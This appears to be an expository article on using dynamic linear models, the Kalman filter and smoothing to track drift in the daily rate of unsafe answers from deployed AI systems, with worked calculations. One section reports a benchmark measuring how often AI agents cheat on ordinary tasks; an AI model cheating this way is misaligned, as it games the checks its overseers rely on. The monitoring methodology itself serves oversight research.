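# Dynamic linear models for tracking drift in the safety metrics of deployed AI systems

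## Safety metrics as measurements repeated over time

A dynamic linear model (DLM) is a statistical model that treats each measurement in a series as a noisy reading of a hidden quantity that moves over time. It splits the series into a slowly changing level, repeating cycles and noise. Forecasters use these models for series such as sales and electricity demand. The safety metrics of deployed AI systems are a newer candidate. A safety metric is a number computed repeatedly from a system's behaviour, such as the share of answers that break a safety rule. Operators want to catch drift, a lasting movement in the metric's underlying value, but one day's reading is usually too noisy to show it.

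A deployed AI system is an AI model in use, together with everything that shapes its answers: the operator's standing instructions, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, the documents and tools it can use, and the filters around it. Any of these can change while the product keeps its name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that providers update models under unchanged names and that businesses fine-tune them, or train them further on their own material. Kaplan reviews two earlier studies that show the result. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations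 had reversed.

Two tests allow a comparison, but a time series requires repeated measurement. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, formalizes this process. Each completed interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback, from which the analyst computes a score for safety, refusal or some other property. The scores in order, or their daily averages, form the series. The question becomes, in Xie's words, "Has the system's behavior changed?" rather than whether one answer is good. Xie proposes running alarms on such a sequence to detect abrupt shifts. A DLM uses the same sequence to estimate the metric's level each day, with a margin of error.

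### The same questions every day

An operator can obtain the daily number from a probe set, which is a fixed set of test prompts sent to the system repeatedly, or from a sample of what real users asked that day. Because a probe set holds the questions constant, a rise in the share of unsafe answers comes from the system or from the grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as unsafe. In sampled traffic, a rise can also come from a change in what users ask. For example, a news story that brings in riskier questions will raise the rate even if the system would answer each question exactly as it did last week.

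One public example of fixed tests is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, keep the items private so that they stay out of training data, and run each new model release on them. One of the 17 benchmarks measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. However, the tracker follows releases, and each new release is a different system. To find out whether Gemini 4 Neon had changed by January, Gray Swan would have to run the same scenarios on it again, and a daily series would require running them every day.

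The scores are also quite uncertain. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If much of that spread comes from chance differences between runs, the score could easily differ by a point or two in a repeat test of the unchanged model.

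A probe set with fixed questions can still miss some changes in a model. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which a growing share was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, with up to three-quarters of the training set harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A daily probe run under one setting can therefore miss drift that users encounter under another. Kaplan also found that the change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour and that a single overall score would have missed it. This is a reason to keep a separate series for each kind of failure.

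### The noise in a daily rate

Suppose an operator sends the same 400 prompts to its system every day and gets an average of about 20 unsafe answers, or 5%. The daily count will vary even if the system doesn't change, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites work by Larsen in which models frequently alternated between refusing and complying with the same harmful prompt when only the random seed or the degree of randomness differed.

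Some basic statistics show how large this variation is. The mean of a random quantity is its long-run average. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which brings the figure back to the original units. Score an unsafe answer as 1 and a safe one as 0, and let p be the probability of an unsafe answer. The mean score is p. With probability p the score lies 1 − p above the mean, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below it, so the variance is

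p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If the answers are independent, meaning that the outcome on one prompt has no bearing on the outcome on another, their variances add up. The number of unsafe answers among n prompts then has variance np(1 − p). The daily rate is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². The variance of the rate is therefore

p(1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.05 and n = 400, the variance is 0.0475/400, or about 0.000119. In percentage points, the variance is 1.19 and the standard deviation is 1.09. The observation variance, V, is the variance of one measurement around the true current value, so V = 1.19 in this example. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for yes-or-no scores and recommends that evaluators report its square root beside every result.

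Sums of many small independent effects tend towards the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within 1.96. If the system has not changed, its measured rate should therefore fall between 2.9% and 7.1% (roughly 12 to 28 unsafe answers) on 95% of days. The difference between two days' rates is noisier because both readings are uncertain. Its standard deviation is √2 × 1.09, or 1.54 percentage points. Kaplan illustrates the same problem with a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. If each test had used 1,000 independent questions, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six.

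For a fixed probe set, p(1 − p)/n is an upper limit on the variance from this kind of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises from the evaluator's choice of questions. When the same questions are repeated, only prediction noise changes the result. If 20 of the 400 prompts always draw an unsafe answer and the other 380 never do, the rate is exactly 5% every day. If instead 40 prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, the mean is still 5% and the standard deviation is 0.79 points. The standard deviation reaches its upper limit of 1.09 points when every prompt has the same 5% chance of failing. Real probe sets lie between these extremes, and the running example uses the upper limit to be cautious.

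Data noise still limits how well the metric generalises beyond the questions it uses. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question and treats the question as the independent unit, because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be correlated. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error. An operator whose 400 prompts are 67 questions in six wordings can track those questions quite precisely from day to day, but knows much less about unsafe behaviour in general.

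The formula can also underestimate the variation because it assumes that answers are independent. A fault that affects every answer on one day, such as a misconfigured grader, adds variation that more prompts won't average out. Where the variation comes mainly from randomness in the model's answers, sampling more answers per prompt reduces it. Four answers to each prompt would cut the variance to a quarter and the standard deviation to 0.54 points, at four times the cost. Prompt sets are often smaller than 400. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) used 100 harmful prompts to test whether OpenAI's GPT-4o mini would refuse, and at a 5% failure rate a daily run of that size would have a standard deviation of up to 2.18 points. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness, a seemingly cheaper remedy, because doing so alters the behaviour under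 test and can bias the score.

### Sampling what users see

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has measured a safety metric from live traffic every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The metric covers content on the platform rather than a model's answers, and a language model is used only to grade that content. But an operator could sample a chatbot's conversations in a similar way, and would face many of the same difficulties.

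Pinterest measures prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would be almost entirely harmless. Pinterest therefore samples items with a probability that rises with their views and with a risk score from a separate model. It then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, which corrects for the oversampling of risky items. For the same number of labels, this sampling method finds 6 to 11 times as many violating items as sampling by views alone.

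Each daily estimate has a 95% confidence interval, a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Dobi and colleagues compute it from the sampling design, using how much the weighted labels vary within the day's sample, and also by redrawing from that sample many times and recomputing the estimate each time. As a rule of thumb, the half-width is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the binomial formula with n as an effective sample size, which is smaller than the number of labels when a few items carry very large weights.

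Sampling error is largest relative to the rate in rare categories. With an effective sample size of 10,000, the 95% interval has a half-width of 0.43 percentage points at a prevalence of 5%, which is less than a tenth of the rate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the half-width is 0.06 points, which is more than half of the rate. Pinterest uses larger samples, stronger targeting or weekly pooling to reduce this error. These methods don't correct the grader's mistakes. If the true rate is 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the violations it reports are false.

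The grader can change too. Because providers update the labelling models, Dobi and colleagues use a pinned version where they can, send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, and retest the labeller on items that experts have already judged. These precautions seem well justified. In one policy area, the labeller caught a share of true violations 4 percentage points higher than a single human reviewer did when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 14 points lower when it used Claude Opus 4.6. Switching from one to the other would have abruptly shifted the published series with no change in what users saw.

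The confidence interval accounts for little besides sampling error. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, day-to-day movement comes less from sampling error than from how the labeller handles borderline cases and from shifts in the mix of topics. If V in a DLM for such a series were set from the sampling formula alone, it would be too low, and some of this extra variation would appear as movement in the estimated level.

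### One observation as a sum

The possible sources of movement can be written into a single equation. Let yₜ be the measured rate on day t:

yₜ = μ₀ + gₜ + sₜ + cₜ + vₜ.

Here μ₀ is the level at the start, the slow trend gₜ is all the gradual movement since then, and sₜ is the sum of the step changes so far. A step change is a sudden, lasting shift, such as might follow a release or a fault. These three terms together make up the level on day t, which is the underlying value of the metric with cycles and noise removed. Drift is movement in gₜ or sₜ. The cycle cₜ repeats at a fixed interval, such as every week, and vₜ is noise with mean zero and variance V.

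Suppose the rate of unsafe answers starts at 5.0%. By day 30, gradual drift has added 0.3 percentage points and a jump after an update has added 0.5. The weekly cycle subtracts 0.2 points that day, and chance adds 0.9. The measured rate is then 6.5%, or 26 unsafe answers out of 400. The operator sees only this total, not how much each factor contributed.

Collecting data for more days does not solve this by itself, because each day adds one observation and several unknowns. For example, four days might produce 20, 22, 19 and 26 unsafe answers. The level may have stayed at about 5.4% while noise caused the variation, or there may have been no noise and the level itself went from 5.0% to 5.5%, down to 4.75% and up to 6.5%. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, as do countless others, including ones with a cycle or a step on the last day.

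To separate noise, cycles and changes in the level, the analyst has to assume something about how each behaves. Noise is independent from day to day, and its variance follows from the number of prompts. A cycle has a known length. The level mostly moves a little at a time. Some of these assumptions can be checked. Kaplan's null test compares two independent samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. An operator could run the probe set twice in one day and see whether the gaps have a standard deviation near 1.54 points. It is harder to establish how far the level can plausibly move overnight, and that assumption determines how much of a surprising reading the dynamic linear model attributes to drift.

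Even with the assumptions settled, a range of levels remains plausible. A DLM represents this range with a probability distribution and revises it as data arrive. The distribution before the day's measurement is the prior, and the distribution after it is the posterior. If the operator's prior for the level is a normal distribution with mean 5.0% and standard deviation 0.5 points, a reading of 6.5% moves the mean only to about 5.3%, because one day's rate is much less certain than the prior. The next morning's prior is this posterior, widened a little because the level may have changed overnight.

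## The dynamic linear model and how it updates

A dynamic linear model turns this daily revision into a fixed calculation. Its observation equation links each measurement to the hidden quantities behind it:

yₜ = F′θₜ + vₜ.

As before, yₜ is the measured rate on day t and vₜ is that day's noise, with variance V. The state, θₜ, is a list of the hidden quantities, which always includes the level and sometimes includes a slope, cycle terms or regression coefficients. F is a list of known numbers, one for each hidden quantity, and F′θₜ is the sum of the hidden quantities, each multiplied by its number.

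The evolution equation describes how the hidden quantities move from one day to the next:

θₜ = Gθₜ₋₁ + ωₜ.

G is a matrix, or square table, of known numbers. Each row contains the weights used to compute one hidden quantity's expected value today from yesterday's state. The error ωₜ is a random change in the state with mean zero and evolution variance W, which is a matrix when the state has several entries. The model starts from a normal distribution for θ₀ with mean m₀ and variance C₀. Any of F, G, V and W can differ from day to day.

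If G leaves the state unchanged and W is zero, the model reduces to ordinary regression with fixed coefficients. *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models* (Oakley, 2019) shows how badly such a regression can forecast, using hourly urine output from heart surgery patients, which doctors watch for signs of kidney failure. One patient's output fell steadily and then jumped at hour 20. Fifteen hours later, a straight line fitted to all the data still forecast a decline, because the old readings counted as much as the new ones.

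The Kalman filter keeps the estimate of the state up to date. Kalman published it in an engineering journal in 1960, in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. Engineers adopted it at once and later used it to determine the orbits of the Voyager spacecraft. Statisticians adopted it more slowly. *Dynamic Linear Models with R* (Petris, Petrone and Campagnoli, 2007) attributes the delay partly to unfamiliar language and partly to the engineers' habit of taking the structure of the system as known. Harrison and Stevens brought a Bayesian version to forecasting in 1976, and West and Harrison's *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models* became its main reference. In a 1989 book, Harvey developed a parallel family called structural time series models, which also split a series into level, slope and cycles and use the same filter.

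We know the laws of motion that govern a spacecraft, but no comparable law for how a chatbot's rate of unsafe answers changes. The operator therefore has to choose G and W and check the choice against the data.

### One day's update

The simplest DLM is the local-level model. Its only hidden quantity is the level, μₜ, and both F and G equal 1:

yₜ = μₜ + vₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + ωₜ.

The level takes a random step each night, and each day's reading scatters around it. The steps are as likely to go up as down, and nothing pulls the level back towards an earlier value.

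Suppose that the data up to yesterday give a normal distribution for the level, with mean mₜ₋₁ and variance Cₜ₋₁. The overnight step leaves the expected level where it was but makes it less certain. Because the step is independent of everything before it, the variances add, and the prior variance for today's level is

Rₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + W.

Today's reading will be today's level plus noise. The forecast for it is therefore fₜ = mₜ₋₁, with forecast variance

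Qₜ = Rₜ + V.

When the reading arrives, the forecast error is eₜ = yₜ − fₜ. The operator now has two independent estimates of today's level: the forecast, whose error has variance Rₜ, and the reading, whose error has variance V. An average that gives weight a to the reading and 1 − a to the forecast has an error variance of

(1 − a)²Rₜ + a²V.

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, set its derivative to zero: −2(1 − a)Rₜ + 2aV = 0. The solution is a = Rₜ/(Rₜ + V). This weight is the gain, the share of the forecast error that the filter adds to its estimate:

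Aₜ = Rₜ/Qₜ.

The new mean is

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + Aₜeₜ,

and substituting the gain into the error variance gives the new variance,

Cₜ = RₜV/Qₜ = AₜV.

Tomorrow's update starts from mₜ and Cₜ, so the operator can store these two numbers and discard the old readings.

For the operator with 400 daily prompts, V is 1.19. Let W be 0.04, which means that the level typically moves by about 0.2 percentage points overnight. Suppose the estimate stands at 5.0% with a variance of 0.199, and today's reading is 7.0%, or 28 unsafe answers. Then:

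R = 0.199 + 0.04 = 0.239

Q = 0.239 + 1.19 = 1.429

e = 7.0 − 5.0 = 2.0

A = 0.239/1.429 = 0.167

m = 5.0 + 0.167 × 2.0 = 5.33

C = 0.167 × 1.19 = 0.199.

The estimate rises by a third of a percentage point, to 5.33%. Uncertainty about the level makes up one-sixth of the forecast variance, so the filter assigns one-sixth of the forecast error to the level and the rest to noise. The variance of the level estimate starts and ends the day at 0.199, the value at which a day's reading removes exactly as much uncertainty as the overnight step adds.

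The filter outputs a probability distribution for the level, here normal with mean 5.33% and standard deviation 0.45 points. The operator can use it to calculate, for example, that the probability of a level above 6% is about 7%, up from about 1% the day before. The filter also gives a distribution for the next reading, with the same mean and a standard deviation of √1.429, or 1.20 points. If the model is right, tomorrow's rate has a 95% probability of falling between 3.0% and 7.7% (roughly 12 to 31 unsafe answers). A forecast for k days ahead has the same mean and a variance of C + kW + V, which grows with k. At 30 days the standard deviation is 1.6 points.

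Dividing today's forecast error of 2.0 by the standard deviation of the forecast distribution gives a standardised forecast error of 1.67. An error at least this large in either direction should occur on about 9% of days, so one such reading is weak evidence of drift.

R, Q, A and C do not depend on the reading itself, so the filter does not widen its margin of error when its forecasts are wrong. A reading of 15% would move the estimate to 6.67% and leave its standard deviation at 0.45 points, even though such a reading should make the operator doubt the model.

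The gain does change in the early days, when the estimate is still poor. If the operator starts with no prior information, the first reading can serve as the first estimate, with variance V. The gain is then 0.51 on day 2, 0.24 on day 5 and 0.18 on day 10, and it settles at 0.167. An operator with prior information can put it into m₀ and C₀. The lecture notes *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models* give an example from West and Harrison's book, about a drug that sold around 100 units a month. Its maker expected an advertising campaign to raise sales by 30%, so the forecaster started from a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 20. The first month's sales were 150, and with a gain of 0.80 the estimate rose to 146. By month ten the gain had fallen to 0.20. Probe runs from before a system's release could similarly supply a starting estimate.

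### What the calculation assumes

The derivation of the gain used only means and variances, so it doesn't require normal errors. Chiani, Petris and Win (2026), in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter*, derive the whole filter this way, treating the forecast and the reading as two measurements of one quantity and applying least squares. Whatever the shape of the errors, the result has the smallest error variance of any unbiased linear estimate. If the errors are normal, the mean and variance also give a full distribution, which the operator needs for statements such as "a 7% probability of a level above 6%". Normality also makes the filter the best estimator of any kind, as Mandap (2026), in *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index*, proves for the local-level model. The normal curve is a fair approximation with about 20 unsafe answers a day, but not with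 one or two.

Linearity means that effects add. A weekly cycle that raises the rate by 0.2 percentage points on Mondays does so whether the level is 1% or 10%. This can't always hold for a percentage, which has to stay between 0 and 100, but it causes little error while the level moves within a narrow range.

The model also assumes that each day's noise is independent of the next day's noise and of the movement of the level, and that the past affects today's state only through yesterday's. A grader fault that lasts a week breaks this assumption because it produces seven errors in the same direction, and most of that error would end up in the filter's estimate of the level. With a gain of 0.167, a constant error of one point would shift the estimate by about 0.7 points after seven days.

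Finally, the state usually changes by small amounts. With W at 0.04 and normal steps, the level moves by less than 0.4 points on 95% of nights, and a 2-point jump would be ten standard deviations. A new release could easily cause a jump that large. The filter would then need many days to catch up, because it would treat most of each day's error as noise.

The recursion takes V and W as known. The analyst either estimates W from past data or sets it indirectly through a discount factor, which controls how fast the weight on old data declines.

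### Missing days and unequal samples

Some days have no reading because a probe run fails or the budget changes. On those days, the filter skips the correction, so the estimate stays at mₜ₋₁ and its variance grows to Rₜ. In the example, three missing days raise the variance from 0.199 to 0.319. The next reading then gets a gain of 0.23 instead of 0.167, because the older information is less reliable.

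If the sample size varies from day to day, only V has to change. Mandap's proof covers this case, provided the variances are known. The table shows how the result of updating a starting estimate of 5.0% with a reading of 7.0% depends on the number of answers. V is 475 divided by the number of answers, in squared percentage points.

| Answers scored | V | Gain | New estimate | Standard deviation |
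|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 5.00% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 4.75 | 0.05 | 5.10% | 0.48 |
| 400 | 1.19 | 0.17 | 5.33% | 0.45 |
| 1,600 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 5.89% | 0.36 |

A run that stops after 100 of the 400 prompts needs more care than the table shows. If those 100 are the easiest questions, the reading is too low as well as noisier, and a larger V accounts only for the noise. The operator should send the prompts in random order, or compare only the prompts that appear in both runs.

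Estimating daily infection rates is closely parallel to tracking a daily safety metric with gaps. Lee, Rempala and Schnell (2026), in *Kalman Filtering and Smoothing for Improving Precision in Horvitz–Thompson Estimation*, applied the method to COVID-19 tests of 11,335 students living on campus at Ohio State University in autumn 2020. Their input was a daily estimate of the share of students infected, corrected for who got tested, along with the variance of each estimate. The university did little testing at weekends, and the researchers treated any day with fewer than 100 tests as missing. The filter still produced an estimate and an interval for those days.

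The Monday estimates were often higher than those of the Friday before. Lee and colleagues suggest that infections may have built up undetected over the weekend, or that students may have infected each other more at weekends. The filter treats a missing day as uninformative, which would be wrong if the break in testing itself raised the infection rate. Similarly, a probe run may fail because engineers are installing an update. The level is then more likely than usual to have moved, and the operator should allow for a larger change than W implies.

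### Adding a slope and other components

The local-level model forecasts no change. If a metric has risen for weeks, the operator may want the forecast to continue the rise. The local linear trend model adds a slope, βₜ, which is the expected daily change in the level:

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + βₜ₋₁ + ω₁ₜ

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + ω₂ₜ.

The state now has two entries, the level μₜ and the slope βₜ. The reading depends directly only on the level, so F is (1, 0). The rows of G are (1, 1), which adds yesterday's slope to yesterday's level, and (0, 1), which carries the slope forward.

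With several hidden quantities, the same update takes matrix form. As Petris and colleagues derive it, the prior mean and variance of the state are

aₜ = Gmₜ₋₁ and Rₜ = GCₜ₋₁G′ + W,

the forecast for the reading has mean and variance

fₜ = F′aₜ and Qₜ = F′RₜF + V,

and the correction is

Aₜ = RₜF/Qₜ, mₜ = aₜ + Aₜeₜ and Cₜ = Rₜ − AₜAₜ′Qₜ.

The prime marks a transpose, which swaps rows and columns. Setting F and G to 1 gives back the local-level formulas. The gain is now a list with one entry for each hidden quantity. C is now a matrix with the variances of the estimates on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. A covariance is positive when two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction.

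The covariances let the filter estimate a slope that nobody measures. If the slope estimate is too low, the forecast of the level will usually be too low, so a reading above the forecast is evidence that the estimates of both level and slope need to rise.

Suppose the operator adds a slope to the example and gives it an evolution variance of 0.0001, so that the slope typically changes by 0.01 points per day from one day to the next. The gains settle at 0.204 for the level and 0.0082 for the slope. If the level is then 5.0% and the slope is 0.02 points a day, the forecast is 5.02%. A reading of 7.0% gives an error of 1.98 points, which raises the level to 5.42% and the slope to 0.036 points a day.

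The small slope has a large effect on long forecasts. This single reading raises the forecast for 30 days later from 5.6% to 6.5%. The standard deviation of the slope estimate is 0.05 points a day, so the true slope could easily be zero or negative. With 400 prompts a day, a slope seems worth including only if the operator expects drift to continue in one direction for months. In the Ohio State data, Lee and colleagues used the filter to set both evolution variances from the readings. By day 102 the slope's evolution variance was practically zero, which left a model very close to the local-level model.

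A slope is one of several components that an analyst can add. Petris (2009), in *dlm*, a guide to the R package of the same name, explains how to combine them. The components' states are stacked one below another, and so are their F lists. The combined G has each component's G along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and the combined W has the same structure. The observation variances are summed. For example, a local linear trend and one harmonic, the sine and cosine pair that describes a cycle, have a joint state with four entries, and F becomes (1, 0, 1, 0).

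The zeros keep the components from affecting each other as they evolve. Their estimates still become correlated, because each reading measures only the sum. Suppose the prior variance is 0.239 for the level and 0.06 for today's cycle term, with no correlation between them, and the reading is again 2 points above the forecast. The filter divides the error in proportion to the variances, adding 0.32 points to the level and 0.08 to the cycle and treating the remaining 1.60 as noise. If the level's share is too large, the cycle's share is probably too small. Only further readings, on days when the cycle term takes other values, can separate the two.

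### Estimates in real time and in hindsight

The estimates so far all come from filtering, which uses the data up to the day in question. Smoothing goes back and revises them with the later readings. It starts from the last filtered estimate and works backwards. In the local-level model, the smoothed mean sₜ and variance Sₜ are

sₜ = mₜ + Bₜ(sₜ₊₁ − mₜ)

Sₜ = Cₜ + Bₜ²(Sₜ₊₁ − Rₜ₊₁),

where Bₜ = Cₜ/Rₜ₊₁. In the example, B is 0.199/0.239, or 0.83. After the reading of 7.0%, the filtered estimate for that day was 5.33%. If the next day's reading is 4.5%, the new filtered estimate is 5.19%, and smoothing lowers the previous day's estimate to 5.22%. The high reading now looks more like noise. If the next reading is 7.0% again, smoothing raises the previous day's estimate to 5.57%.

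Smoothing gives more precise estimates than filtering because it also uses later data. Petris and colleagues fitted a local-level model to 100 yearly measurements of the Nile's flow. At year 50, the variance of the estimated level was 4,031 with filtering and 2,326 with smoothing. In the running example, smoothing cuts the standard deviation of the estimate in the middle of a long series from 0.45 to 0.33 points. On the last day the two methods agree, since there are no later data.

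An alarm has to use the filtered estimate, because the operator can't wait for next month's readings. Smoothing is more useful in an investigation, when the operator knows that the metric rose and wants to find out when it started. A report should state which of the two it shows, because a smoothed curve can make a rise look obvious from the start even though nobody could have seen it at the time.

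Lee and colleagues tested filtering and smoothing on simulated epidemics, where they knew the true infection rate. Each simulation followed 10,000 people over 21 days, with an infection rate that started at 2% and typically peaked near 5%. They ran 100 simulations for each of four testing schedules. Both methods came much closer to the true rate than the raw daily estimates did, and smoothing was often the closest. This is encouraging for safety metrics, which may lie in the same range and have similar noise.

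The intervals did less well, as the 95% intervals from both methods contained the true rate in fewer than 95% of the simulations on some days. The shortfall tended to be worst for smoothing when the simulation included two days without tests. One likely reason is that both methods favour gradual change, so their estimates lag behind or flatten a fast change. Another is that the intervals are calculated as if the estimated evolution variances were exact. Lee and colleagues tried giving the filtered estimate the wider interval of the raw daily reading, but these intervals were often far too wide. Using a weighted mix of the raw and filtered estimates brought coverage closer to 95% but made the errors larger.

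An operator of a deployed system can compare its readings with their forecasts, but can't run the same check because the true level is never visible. If many more than 5% of readings fall outside their 95% forecast intervals, then V or W is too small or the model has the wrong form, and the model's interval for the level is probably too narrow as well.

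## Setting how fast the level may move

A dynamic linear model needs values for V and W before it can process its first reading. In the local-level model, the estimate depends mainly on their ratio, W/V, which Petris and colleagues call the signal-to-noise ratio. The higher the ratio, the more of an unexpected reading the filter treats as drift rather than noise. In the running example, the ratio is 0.04/1.19, or 0.0336.

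The link between this ratio and the gain follows from the update formulas. Once the filter has settled, C, R and A stop changing. In this steady state C = AV, and the definition of the gain, A = R/(R + V), rearranges to R = AV/(1 − A). Because W = R − C,

W = AV/(1 − A) − AV = A²V/(1 − A),

and dividing by V gives

W/V = A²/(1 − A).

An operator who has chosen the ratio r = W/V can solve this equation for the gain:

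A = (r/2)(√(1 + 4/r) − 1).

For r = 0.0336, this gives a gain of 0.167, the same as in the worked update. The level estimate there had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, compared with 1.09 for a single day's reading. To get a standard deviation of 0.45 from one day's reading alone, the operator would need about 2,400 prompts instead of 400.

The table shows the effect of other values of W with V held at 1.19. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate around a level that never moves, so it measures only noise.

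| Typical overnight change (points) | W | Gain | Standard deviation given by the filter | Weight on the last 7 days | Movement of the estimate when the level is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 47% | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 72% | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 92% | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 | over 99% | 0.70 |

With W at 1, the estimated level of an unchanged system would be off by more than 1.4 points on about one day in 20. Even at lower gains, the false movement can look like drift, because each day's estimate carries over most of the previous day's. With a gain of 0.167, consecutive estimates of a constant level have a correlation of 0.83, so a chance high can last for a week. In a test series from *Emperical Study on Various Symmetric Distributions for Modeling Time Series* (2024), the fitted variances were 0.0102 for the level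 and 1.043 for the noise, which implies a gain of only 0.09, yet the estimated trend still rose and fell with the fluctuations in the data.

### How quickly old readings lose weight

In the steady state, the update is a weighted average of today's reading and yesterday's estimate: mₜ = Ayₜ + (1 − A)mₜ₋₁. Yesterday's estimate is itself such an average, and substituting repeatedly gives

mₜ = A[yₜ + (1 − A)yₜ₋₁ + (1 − A)²yₜ₋₂ + …].

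The weight on a reading falls by the same proportion each day. With a gain of 0.167, today's reading gets 16.7% of the weight, yesterday's 13.9% and the one from a week ago 4.6%. The weight halves about every four days.

Forecasters called this average exponential smoothing and used it for sales and stock levels, usually without a probability model. The local-level model gives the same forecasts and adds a margin of error. Petris and colleagues compare the two on 87 years of precipitation at Lake Superior. Exponential smoothing gave the newest reading a weight of 0.097, and the variances fitted to the local-level model imply a gain of 0.107.

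The effect of a poor starting estimate also fades at this rate. If the operator starts 3 points too high, that error adds less than 0.1 points to the estimate after 19 days.

### The cost of a wrong W

Suppose the operator uses a gain of A, while the level's true evolution variance is w. The error in today's estimate is then (1 − A) times the sum of yesterday's error and the overnight step, minus A times the noise in today's reading. Its variance settles at

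[A²V + (1 − A)²w]/[A(2 − A)].

The first term in the numerator comes from noise that enters the estimate, and the second from the estimate's lag behind the level. If w is 0.04, the best possible standard deviation is 0.45 points. Setting W too high or too low by a factor of four raises the standard deviation only to 0.50 points.

A wrong W distorts the margin of error more. With W at 0.01, the filter gives a standard deviation of 0.32 points when the true figure is 0.50, and its 95% intervals contain the level only about 79% of the time. With W at 0.16, it gives 0.60 points, and the intervals are too wide. When the right W is uncertain, a slightly high value seems safer for reporting intervals.

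A wrong value of W can be detected from the forecast errors, which are uncorrelated from day to day when the model is correct. If W is too low, the estimate lags and consecutive errors tend to have the same sign, while if W is too high, the estimate overreacts and the signs tend to alternate. But even when W is wrong by a factor of four, the correlation between consecutive errors is only about 0.11 in either direction. An operator would need roughly 320 days of data to distinguish a correlation of that size from chance.

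Donker van Heel, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-based filtering under misspecification*, study the same problem for a much wider class of filters. They prove upper bounds on the average squared error that hold even when the assumed model is wrong, and the analyst can often choose the update rate that minimizes the bound. The error doesn't shrink to zero as the series gets longer, because the target keeps moving between readings. In simulations of nonlinear models, some common filters became unstable when the true state moved a lot. The local-level filter avoids this because its update is linear and its gain stays between 0 and 1.

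### Choosing W by judgement

How far a metric might move in a month is easier to judge than how far it might move overnight. The level's typical movement over k days is √(kW). With W at 0.04, that is 1.1 points in 30 days and 3.8 points in a year.

The yearly figure is large for a metric that starts at 5%, so a W of 0.04 suits a system that changes often. An operator who expects gradual movement of about half a point a month would set W to 0.5²/30, or 0.008, which gives a gain of 0.08. The estimate of monthly movement should exclude jumps at releases, because the operator knows the release dates and can allow for those jumps separately.

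### Estimating W from past readings

The operator can also look for the values of V and W that best explain past readings. The likelihood of a pair of values is the probability density that the model assigns to the readings that actually occurred. If the model is right, the forecast errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance Qₜ. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the likelihood is therefore

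ℓ(V, W) = −½ Σ (log Qₜ + eₜ²/Qₜ).

The first term penalises wide forecasts, and the second penalises errors that are large for the width of the forecast. With V = 1.19, Q is 1.43 when W is 0.04 and 2.89 when W is 1. A forecast error of 2 points adds −1.58 to the sum with the smaller W and −1.22 with the larger, which favours the larger W. An error of 0.5 points adds −0.27 and −0.57, which favours the smaller W. A larger V would also explain frequent large errors. V and W can be distinguished only by the pattern of the data over time, because noise is gone the next day but a movement of the level remains.

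A computer finds the maximum by running the filter with successive pairs of values and moving towards higher likelihoods. Petris and colleagues recommend starting the search from several points, because the likelihood can have more than one peak or be nearly flat. For Lake Superior, they estimated V at 9.47 (standard error 1.51) and W at 0.121 (standard error 0.103). The estimate of V is fairly precise, but W could easily be twice as large or close to zero.

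W is hard to estimate because it contributes little to the daily changes. The difference between two consecutive readings has variance W + 2V, or 2.42 in the running example, and W accounts for less than 2% of it. Between readings 60 days apart, the level's movement contributes as much variance as the noise, but a four-month series contains only two non-overlapping 60-day spans.

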